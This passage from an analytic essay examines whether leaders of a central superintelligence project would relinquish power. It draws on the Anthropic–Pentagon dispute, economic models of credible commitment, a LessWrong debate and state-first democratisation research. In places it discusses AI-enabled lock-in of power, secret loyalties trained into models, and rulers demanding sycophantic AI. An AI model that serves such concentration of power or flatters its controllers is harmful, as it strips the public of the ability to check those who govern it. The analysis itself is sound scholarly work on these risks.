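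That autumn the department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its contractors or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

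The government had a serious democratic argument, because Americans had elected the president and not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the president and the people. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

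Anthropic sued under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 the District Court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials had written after taking two of the three measures. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

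National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference between the California and Washington cases. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The law in the Washington case applies to anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

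The courts also emphasised different facts. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use and could not directly see how the department used the model. The majority in Washington thought that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Both findings may be right, because a developer can shape a model's behaviour before delivery even if it loses all access afterwards. A secret loyalty could get into an army in the same way.

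Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government put pressure on Anthropic without using force, and the company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But Anthropic could sue the government, and the public learned about private emails between Amodei and a senior official through the lawsuit. Anthropic's refusal also did not amount to a veto. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

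A central project would remove this option. If only one company made advanced AI, its refusal would be a veto over the armed forces, which few governments would tolerate. If the government owned the only project, no independent company could refuse. In April the appeals court described the risk to Anthropic as "relatively contained" because it was financial harm to a single company. The same disagreement with a sole developer would be about who governs the country.

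### Companies and the state in China

A Chinese developer would have little chance of winning a similar lawsuit. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have also had to satisfy regulators about security and political content.

The Chinese state can influence a company without owning half of it. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. A few months earlier, regulators had stopped a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

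Chinese officials can therefore monitor a company and put heavy pressure on its leaders, but citizens cannot vote the officials out. The state still depends on private companies for some of its best AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its chief executive's complaint about the shortage of Huawei chips suggests that the government cannot simply give developers what they need. Merging all of a country's laboratories would probably change the distribution of power less in China than in the United States, because the Communist Party already has authority over every Chinese laboratory.

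### No single authority

Some people oppose concentrating power in either a company or a government. In a Wall Street Journal article in July 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "seems dangerous" to believe that AI is safe only under an extreme concentration of power. He wants everyone to have superintelligence and predicts an economy of small businesses, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’*. Meta has long promoted open models, so his argument also supports its business strategy.

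Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, takes a similar position in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He thinks the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, rather than the virtue or genius of its presidents. He accepts that the risks from AI are real, but says that some of the threats behind McCarthyism and the mass surveillance exposed by Edward Snowden were real too, and that people later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means". He compares this to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

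This directly challenges the sequencing claim, though an analogy with revolutions is not much evidence on its own. Barak also concedes that the technological trend is unfavourable to his argument. In the 1970s computers became small and cheap enough for people to own, while the best AI systems need ever larger data centres. He replies that people and legislatures can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against freedom.

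Having several competing developers does well on most of the four tests. Customers can leave, rivals can expose misconduct, and no single company has overwhelming force. But each company's owners decide who leads it, and competition does not stop a company from doing something dangerous that its customers want. Some institution has to be able to restrain all the developers at once without becoming a central project itself.

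### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States has only the beginnings of such a supervisor. In September 2026, Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to do this, work with external auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams.

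In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and it told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

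CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met members of the Force on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controlling its models by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have a board committee review its compliance.

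The accord should give outsiders a better view of what the companies are doing, although each company will hire its own auditor. None of these commitments lets an outsider dismiss an executive or stop a training run. The Force is also poorly placed to prevent misuse by the president, because Clayton, Vance and Bessent all belong to his administration.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which coordinates AI investigations and works with the Super Intelligence Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should, if asked, notify the task force before they bring charges in cases involving AI. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it could also help an administration protect friendly companies and pursue unfriendly ones, which is a concern after the dispute with Anthropic.

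The companies have their own reasons to support oversight of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

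### What experts and the public think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the best recent survey of experts, is about risks and responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers.

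One of the risks was power centralisation, which the survey defined as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Experts on this risk gave it an average 18 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 25 percent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continued their existing practices. The average was 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms, so 18 percent is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship.

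With the same precautions, the experts' estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk from racing, fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent. The experts may have had different precautions in mind, and the survey's estimates are imprecise. But if they are right that ordinary measures work better against racing than against concentrated power, there is less reason to concentrate power to stop a race.

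When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent. The experts also rated responsibility for each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. For most risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 both for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI received a 2 or 3. "Responsibility" combined obligation, ability and causal influence, so a high rating for governments does not imply that they should own AI.

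The American public has little confidence in either companies or the government on AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the US government to regulate it effectively. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in the companies, and 62 percent had little or none in the government. Among 1,013 AI experts, the figures were 55 and 53 percent. The survey took place before the events of 2026, and Pew asked about the government as a regulator, so the results do not show whether people would trust a government that built AI itself.

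Some voters might not want strong checks on their leaders. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. Even in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, 31 percent thought so, and they might accept a leader whom nobody could easily remove.

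## Whether those in control would give power back

If the leaders of a central project became too strong for anyone to remove, their rule would be temporary only if they chose to end it. They might give power back because refusing would be dangerous, or because they wanted to keep their word. Automated armies and workforces would make refusing much safer, so the decision would depend more on the leaders' character.

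### Why a promise to step down is hard to believe

A leader who needs support may promise to step down later, but he may no longer need that support when the time comes to keep the promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its account of the research behind that year's economics prize, uses this commitment problem to explain why harmful political institutions often last. The problem also applies to citizens, who could offer a ruler wealth and safety in return for his power but break their promise once he has stepped down.

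In an example with invented numbers, keeping power is worth 100 to a ruler, and handing it over as promised is worth 75, because he would keep his freedom, his wealth and an honourable place in history. If he breaks the promise, he loses everything with probability q, for instance because his soldiers turn against him. Breaking the promise is worth (1 − q) × 100 on average, so he keeps his promise only if q is at least 25 percent.

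| Situation | Value of handing over | Chance of losing everything if he breaks the promise | Value of breaking the promise | Does he hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He depends on human forces | 75 | 30% | 70 | Yes |
| He has automated forces | 75 | 2% | 98 | No |
| He depends on human forces and fears reprisals after leaving | 60 | 30% | 70 | No |
| He has automated forces and badly wants to keep his word | 99 | 2% | 98 | Yes |

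Automated forces change the ruler's decision even though his wishes stay the same. At q = 2 percent, he hands over power only if he values doing so at 98 or more, almost as much as he values power.

The example also assumes that everyone can tell when he has broken his promise. A ruler who promised to leave "once the danger has passed" never has to refuse openly, because he can keep saying it hasn't passed yet. If the people who would punish him recognised the breach only half the time, a 30 percent risk would fall to 15 percent and he would stay.

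### How English kings came to keep their promises

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes rulers who broke their promises for decades and then largely stopped. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. At the end of that year he paid the interest but kept the principal, and he forced the lenders to renew the loan year after year. His son Charles I cut the interest rate and did not repay the principal until 1628.

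A king with a good reputation can borrow again, which gives him a reason to repay. North and Weingast think this incentive often fails when it matters most, because a king fighting a war for survival cares little about future loans. It also failed when kings found someone else to borrow from. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. An AI workforce would similarly give a ruler an alternative to relying on the people he had made promises to.

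England's Parliament found that taking powers away from the king was not enough. It abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court, in 1641 and later the monarchy, but after the monarchy returned in 1660 the kings began to extend their power again. James II rewrote the charters of many boroughs to keep out his Whig opponents, and those boroughs then sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of them a Whig. He might have escaped most checks on his power if he had not turned on his own supporters, who joined the opposition and helped remove him in 1688.

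According to North and Weingast, two features made the settlement after 1688 self-enforcing. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove a third was credible, and the Declaration of Rights made clear what would trigger it. Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax for the king to govern and to fight France. In the example's terms, the threat raised q and the money made keeping the promise more attractive. A central project could easily match the money by offering its leaders a comfortable retirement, but a credible threat to remove them is harder to arrange. North and Weingast think the earlier revolt against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

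They also ask why Parliament did not go on to interfere with property as the king had. Part of their answer is that the revolutionaries of 1641 had destroyed the royal administration that enforced this interference, so nobody could inherit it. The leaders of a central project, by contrast, would have a working system of control to pass on, and whoever received it could misuse it as easily as they could.

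The main evidence that people believed the new promises is the growth of government debt, from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, object that lenders went on demanding a high risk premium for decades, and that the premium even rose. Cox (2012) notes that scholars disagree about how much changed in 1688, though his own work supports North and Weingast. The government may have been able to borrow far more while still paying high interest, since investors had good reason to wait until the promises had been tested. That is discouraging for a promise about superintelligence, which people would have to judge within months.

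A formal veto does not guarantee that a promise to give power back will be kept. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that vetoes make promises more credible only when the parties involved have the right mix of interests. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions in dictatorships restrain a leader only if they give other powerful people access to the state, which makes those people potential challengers. By these arguments, a supervisory council would not restrain the leaders of a central AI project if its members all profited from the project or controlled none of its machines.

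### Sharing power under threat

The English king reached a settlement with wealthy people who already had some power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites gave votes to poorer people who would then tax them. In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority can overthrow it only at certain times, such as during a crisis. The elite can then offer money or votes. Money is a weak offer because the payments will stop once the danger passes. Votes let the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

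Suppose the elite promises 10 a year but will pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is one year in ten, the promise is worth 1 a year on average after the first payment, and the poor may well insist on the vote. If it is nine years in ten, the promise is worth 9 a year, and they may settle for money. In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) suggest that this is why Germany, whose socialist party was the most developed of its time, built a welfare state. They later issued a correction to the paper, so its finer results need some caution.

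If a revolution is never possible, the elite in the model offers neither money nor the right to vote. An authority with a reliable automated army would be in that position once the army was ready.

The model also assumes that nobody can take away the right to vote once it has been granted. Real elites sometimes do, and Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, mention many Latin American coups that aimed to reduce redistribution. A ruler who held free elections but kept the only superintelligence could reverse any result he disliked, so a real handover of power would have to include the AI.

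Some of the history fits the theory well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany. Their rulers may have feared revolution, or they may have responded to the same ideas as the revolutionaries.

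People who expect a central AI project to hand over power voluntarily are relying on its leaders' values. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably helped extend the vote, especially to women, but they consider the threat of revolution the major factor in extending it to the poor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

### How much a secure ruler can promise

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows that a ruler's credibility depends closely on his being in danger. He imagines an island whose ruler needs captains to fight off challengers, who arrive at random. The ruler promises the captains a share of his income, but after a victory he could keep it all.

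If each captain deals with the ruler alone, the ruler can cheat one without the others finding out, so he can't credibly promise them much. If the captains meet regularly at a court, they all learn when he cheats one of them, and they can all desert him before the next battle. A ruler is better off with such a court, even though its members can bring him down, because it lets him recruit more people.

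We can work out how much he can promise if the two sides in every battle are equally strong. Say he discounts future income at a rate of δ a year and pays the captains a share x. His prospects are then worth (1 − x)R/(δ + λ/2), because he loses half of his battles. If he cheats, he keeps the whole income until the next challenger arrives, and then he certainly loses. That is worth R/(δ + λ). Paying is better as long as

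x ≤ λ/(2(δ + λ))

With a discount rate of 5 percent, a ruler who expects a challenger every five years can credibly promise up to 40 percent of his income. If he expects one every 20 years, the limit is 25 percent, and if he expects one every 100 years, it is about 8 percent. A ruler who will never face a challenger can't credibly promise anything.

Myerson's model gives some support to the sequencing claim, because people who want power have a selfish reason to accept limits while they still need help gaining it. A company that depends on its engineers, or a government that needs its allies' chip factories, might agree to real checks in return for that help. But the bargain in the model is between a leader and the people who help him win, not the general population. Even a ruler who kept every promise to those supporters might share power with nobody else.

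### Fear of leaving office

Rulers may also cling to power because they fear what their successors will do to them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model power struggles in which a dictator can repress her opponents and the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Repression makes a challenge less likely for now, but it also earns the dictator a reputation for repression. If she is defeated, that reputation gives the new leader more reason to kill her, in case she returns.

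The dictator therefore has more to lose, and she chooses loyal advisers over competent ones. In the model, incompetence makes an adviser loyal because he can't tell when the regime is weak enough to betray. The dictator ends up badly informed and makes disastrous mistakes. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin ordered after years of promoting old associates, including up to seven former bodyguards. Examples chosen to fit a theory can't confirm it, but Egorov and Sonin also cite broader evidence that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their tenure.

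A central project could fall into this trap by acting on the sequencing claim. If its leaders had disabled other countries' data centres by force, or threatened to, many people would want them prosecuted. An amnesty could raise the value of leaving from 60 back to 75, but only if the leaders trusted the next government to honour it.

### The claim that secure power improves people

In a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) argues that AI could break this pattern by making rulers truly safe. Herd thinks the struggle for power has corrupted past rulers, and that secure power "probably purifies".

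Herd starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than ill, and that their circumstances determine how well they behave and, over time, what sort of people they become. Past rulers' circumstances were dreadful because they risked torture and death if they fell, needed other people's labour, and had advisers who lied to them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could get honest answers. He could also make everybody else rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd expects that after decades or centuries of reflection, such a ruler would probably want roughly what most people want for themselves.

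Herd blames most historical cruelty on greed and ignorance. He argues that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for money and rarely out of sadism, though he admits he learned about serfdom entirely from AI models. He also describes a Soviet regional chief who promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that later output collapsed, which a competent adviser would have prevented.

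If one powerful person controlled superintelligence for as long as he liked, Herd predicts a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a very bad one. He thinks a lasting mediocre outcome is unlikely. He says repeatedly that he is very unsure. He would rather slow down AI development, and he thinks a small group would be safer than one person, especially under democratic direction. He supports concentrated power only as an alternative to rivals who each command an AGI, or to a world where most people own AI that could build superweapons. Another alternative to concentrated power would be several developers under a strong regulator, none with a decisive lead.

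Herd's argument gives no reason to expect a ruler to give power back. The ruler he describes shares his wealth and improves his opinions while staying in power. Herd even doubts that such a ruler would commit himself to any future path, because this would mean giving up freedom. So if Herd is right, permanent rule might turn out well, but no one could rely on the ruler's promise to end it.

### The case that it makes them worse

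Herd wrote the post as part of a debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it. They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds over a month and still disagreed when they published their final statements in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026).

cousin_it argues that people have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them and less accountability, and he too gives Leopold II's treatment of Belgians and Congolese as an example. Herd's reply is that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, while a ruler with superintelligence would not need to exploit anybody. But cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and that did not protect them. They did have land that settlers wanted, so the example supports Herd's view that greed is to blame. It also shows why it is dangerous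 to be useless to a powerful neighbour and in the way. And a ruler with resources to spare might prefer to spend them on new creatures of his own design.

Even a kind ruler could impose his religion or ideology on everyone. Herd expects honest advice from the AI to correct such mistakes, whereas cousin_it thinks rulers want yes-men and will ask for a yes-man AI. cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude. That dispute was about what the AI would agree to do, so it is weaker evidence about whether officials want it to flatter them. Herd grants in a footnote that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that a ruler might tell his AI to be sycophantic.

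Several readers doubted that safety leads to moral growth. One observed that many people in rich countries are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might reshape the culture until everyone admired him. Another argued that people often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and that superintelligence would offer a ruler endless pleasant distractions instead.

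The two writers also disagree about how generous people are. To cousin_it, easily preventable homelessness shows that human goodness has a low upper limit. Herd answers that a ruler who gave away 1 percent of a vastly larger economy could make everyone better off than they are today. This would be possible if that economy were more than 100 times the size of the present one. But people could have all the goods they wanted and still be unable to refuse the ruler's orders.

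### Experiments on power and corruption

Psychologists have tested whether power changes people, though only on a very small scale. In 1972 David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise a simulated task. He gave half of them powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers. Almost all of that half used their powers, and they rated their workers' performance lower than the other supervisors did. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment was too small to prove much. *Replications of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, a thesis that set out to repeat the experiment some 40 years later, reports that none of the specialists consulted knew of a published replication.

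Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran larger experiments with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Leaders had complete control over payouts to themselves and their followers, and could choose one that was good for the group or one that gave themselves more but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much choice each had over the payouts. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more of either.

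The second experiment had 240 participants and tracked leaders over time. Honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and started with high testosterone.

These leaders could do as they liked with the payouts, and those with more power still behaved worse. This is evidence against the idea that fear and rivalry explain all corruption. Herd could reply that the leaders wanted the money, whereas a ruler with superintelligence would have everything money can buy. Researchers cannot test that in a laboratory, or observe a leader there for a century.

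Other results are more favourable to Herd's view. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people who cared little about being moral, and less in people for whom being moral was an important part of their identity. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes antisocial behaviour to the first but not the second. The security Herd describes is partly control over one's own life, but his ruler would also have more power over other people than anyone in history. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, concludes that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement but that its consequences are not always predictably negative.

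Herd expects reflection to make a ruler's beliefs and values more coherent. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* summarises an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval that suggests how this could go wrong. The researchers asked people what would be fair in three games, had them play the games for money a week later, and then asked again. People adjusted their principles to fit the role they had played and the choices they had made. A ruler could likewise make his beliefs and values coherent by deciding that whatever he has done was right.

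### Who ends up in control

If power brings out traits people already have, a great deal depends on who gets it. Herd thinks that well under 1 percent of people are simply sadistic towards most others, but he agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. If 1 percent of people are malevolent and they are five times as likely as others to reach the top, they make up about 5 percent of the people there, or about 9 percent if they are ten times as likely. So Herd's range of 1 to 10 percent is reasonable if sadism is the only worry.

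A ruler can wish everyone well and still refuse to give up power because he sincerely believes that he governs better than anyone else would. Such people are more likely to win power than those who doubt their right to rule. In the debate, Herd suggests that good people would overcome their scruples about seizing power once their AI told them that things would go much worse otherwise. Every year after that, the AI could tell them that stepping down would also make things much worse.

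Dividing control among several people helps if they are chosen independently. If each member of a group of five has a 5 percent chance of being malevolent, the chance of a malevolent majority is only about 0.1 percent. But leaders usually choose their colleagues, and Melnick et al. found that they remove the ones they distrust, so one person may get the group he wants.

The person who makes the promise may also not be the one who has to keep it. Suppose the danger lasts through three successive leaders, each of whom is 90 percent likely to honour the promise. The chance that all three do is 73 percent, and the way the second and third leaders came to power could lower it further.

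### What security does to both kinds of motive

Herd and the economists agree that rulers respond to their circumstances, but they focus on different ones. By making rulers secure, AI would remove both the fear that makes them repress people and cling to power and the dependence on others that made kings repay their loans and elites extend the vote.

In the example, removing the fear of reprisals raises the value of handing over power from 60 to 75, while automated forces raise the value of breaking the promise from 70 to 98. With these numbers, no longer depending on others affects the ruler's decision more than no longer fearing reprisals, so the ruler still stays in power.

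The security would also last only as long as the ruler kept power. If he gave his AI to an elected government, he would become a private citizen whom that government could put on trial, so he could be afraid to leave office even if he felt entirely safe in it.

Abundance is the best reason to expect a different result. If the world became rich enough, a former ruler could live better than any billionaire does now and would lose only control. Someone who had wanted power for comfort or safety might then value a handover at 98 or 99, but someone who enjoys being in charge would not. Economists have found that many people will accept less money to keep making a decision themselves. Bargains that give former leaders secure control over their own lives, but none over other people's, might therefore persuade some of them. For the others, something would have to raise q again, perhaps AI systems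 that enforce the promise.

### How AI could make the result permanent

A broken promise to give power back matters less if the regime will collapse anyway. Rulers have always died eventually, and many lost power sooner because people rebelled or their supporters deserted them. Herd treats these limits as one reason no past ruler was truly secure, and AI could weaken each limit.

Death would be less of a limit on a ruler's power if AI produced medicines that greatly slowed ageing. Even without them, the ruler could order his AI systems to obey a chosen heir or to carry out his policies after his death. An ordinary succession gives rivals an opening because generals and ministers have to decide whom to follow, whereas these AI systems would already have their instructions.

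Rebels would find it hard to organise under an AI that could read every message and watch every street. Herd thinks that a tyrant with superintelligence could be sure of surviving a revolt and would only have to decide how much force to use. He also expects that AI could control information so well that martyrs would inspire few others to rebel. And if the ruler needed no human supporters, nobody close to him could bring him down by changing sides.

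A regime can be locked in without being invincible. If it has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of falling within about 14 years. At 0.1 percent a year, that period is about 690 years, and at 0.01 percent it is about 6,900. For everyone alive at the time, an AI that made collapse very rare would have much the same effect as one that made it impossible.

Herd doubts that a ruler would lock in his *values*, because people seldom choose to prevent themselves from changing their minds. Even bad policies might then be temporary, if only because the ruler eventually got bored with them. He accepts that there could be a looser lock-in at first, since leaders attract flatterers and tend to double down on their mistakes. But however often a ruler changes his mind, nobody else can replace him. This is enough to defeat the sequencing claim, under which people would get their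 power back.

Even this kind of regime could fall. Members of a ruling group could use their own AI systems against one another, and settlements around distant stars might eventually become hard to control. Someone who wants a handover would do better to rely on the engineers the regime still needs early on, because they can demand one without destroying anything. But if the danger that justified the central project lasts until machines can do the engineers' jobs, the people best able to enforce the promise to give power back will have lost their leverage by the time it is supposed to be kept.

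## What happened when strong authority came before liberalisation

Many governments have asked people to accept strong rule now in return for freedom later, though nobody has yet held the kind of power a central AI project might. The state-first argument, as political scientists call it, holds that a country should build a strong state before it democratises. They have disputed it since the 1960s and tested it on records that go back to 1789.

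### From Sun Yat-sen to Mansfield and Snyder

Sun Yat-sen, who led the Chinese Nationalist Party (the Kuomintang), wrote one of the most detailed plans of this kind in his *Fundamentals of National Reconstruction* (1924). The army would unify China, and the party would then govern alone during a period of "political tutelage" while it taught citizens to govern themselves. A county could elect its own officials once it had completed a census and a land survey, organised its police, built its roads and trained its people to use their political rights. When more than half of the provinces had reached that stage, a national assembly would adopt a constitution. The party would decide whether a county had met these conditions, even though it would lose its monopoly on power if enough counties did.

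Samuel Huntington set out the general argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He thought the amount of government a country has matters more than its form. He argued that schools, cities and economic growth bring new groups into politics, and that riots and coups follow if these groups' demands grow faster than the institutions that handle them. Francis Fukuyama later made a similar claim about the quality of government. A review published by Oxfam quotes him as writing that countries that democratised before building modern states have had much more trouble governing well than those that inherited such states from absolute monarchs.

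Mansfield and Snyder (2005), in *Prone to Violence*, published in The National Interest, reported that countries with weak institutions and incomplete democratic transitions are four times more likely than other states to become involved in wars. They therefore wanted open political competition to wait until institutional reform was well under way. They judged that Malaysia was probably ready to democratise further and that Pakistan and Iraq were not. Because their figure is about incomplete transitions, it is also evidence against a long halfway stage, which any gradual handover would have to go through.

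### Carothers's reply and the exchange that followed

Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, disputed the premise that autocrats are better than new democracies at building the rule of law and a working state. Impartial courts and equality before the law threaten an autocrat directly. So does a civil service with its own authority, because its officials can refuse him. Wanting economic growth doesn't give him enough reason to accept these threats, since an economy can grow a good deal without much progress towards the rule of law.

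Carothers accepted that democracy needs a state with a monopoly of force and a minimal ability to function, but he saw no reason to wait for one that is efficient and impartial. He did not want immediate elections everywhere, and for countries with poor prospects he recommended gradualism, which means starting at once with small steps such as local elections and room for independent media. People outside the government then gain some power early instead of waiting for all of it, as they would under sequencing.

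The *Journal of Democracy* published a debate on Carothers's article in July 2007. In their *Exchange* (2007) with him, Mansfield and Snyder repeated that states with a functioning bureaucracy and the beginnings of a legal system have often democratised peacefully, and that democratising before these are in place risks bloodshed. According to *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007), Carothers answered that they had mischaracterised his analysis and had not challenged his central claim that authoritarian rule is at odds with building a democratic state.

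Fukuyama, in a contribution also titled *Exchange* (2007), largely agreed with Carothers about delaying democracy. But he thought Carothers had neglected an earlier step, creating a coherent nation, which usually means changing borders or moving populations and has seldom happened without violence. Sheri Berman, in *The Vain Hope for Correct Timing*, doubted that any sequence could be the right one. Western Europe's path to democracy included many false starts and failed liberalisations, and she argued that these contributed to later success by helping to discredit the old elites. Her argument holds only if a country survives its failures and can try again.

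Europe may be a poor model for building a strong state before liberalising, although it is the one usually cited. *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* (2015) argues that European rulers already faced strong institutional constraints when they began large-scale state-building after the military revolution of the sixteenth century. England's kings, for example, had to deal with Parliament long before they had a modern administration. If that is right, Europe's strong states developed alongside checks on their rulers, rather than under rulers who accumulated power first and accepted checks afterwards.

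### Tests across countries

Old land registers supply some of the best statistical evidence for the state-first argument. In *State First, Then Democracy* (working paper 2015, published as an article in 2017), D'Arcy and Nistotskaya argue that a state must be able to monitor citizens and punish those who don't contribute before it can provide good public services. Few people would vote for their government to start monitoring them, so a country that democratises early may be left with a weak state.

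As a measure of how much each state could observe, the paper scores its land registers for every year before it became a democracy, giving more points for maps than for written lists and more for wider coverage. Sweden and Finland score highest, at 335, and Greece scores 37. (By the paper's own scale, Sweden's total should be about 310, unless the text misdescribes its early registers, but the difference would hardly affect the results.) After allowing for factors such as the length and level of democracy and the complexity of the economy, countries with higher scores have more effective governments, less corruption and lower infant mortality. A score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 11 more points on the international PISA tests for 15-year-olds.

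The sample includes only countries that had been democratic for at least ten years, so it leaves out states that grew strong under an autocrat and stayed autocratic. An invented example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose 100 autocracies build strong states and 100 weak states democratise at once. Of the autocracies, 20 eventually become lasting democracies, and 15 of these are well governed. Of the weak states, 50 remain democratic, and 25 of these are well governed. Among the lasting democracies, 75 percent of those that built the state first are well governed, against 50 percent of those that democratised first. But of all the countries that started on each path, 15 percent of those that built the state first become well-governed democracies, against 25 percent of those that democratised first.

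In *State First?* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2020), Andersen and Doucette distinguish two kinds of state strength: control over territory and bureaucratic quality, meaning that officials apply the law rigorously and impartially. They measured both in the year of each country's first transition to democracy, before democracy could have influenced either, and tracked later changes.

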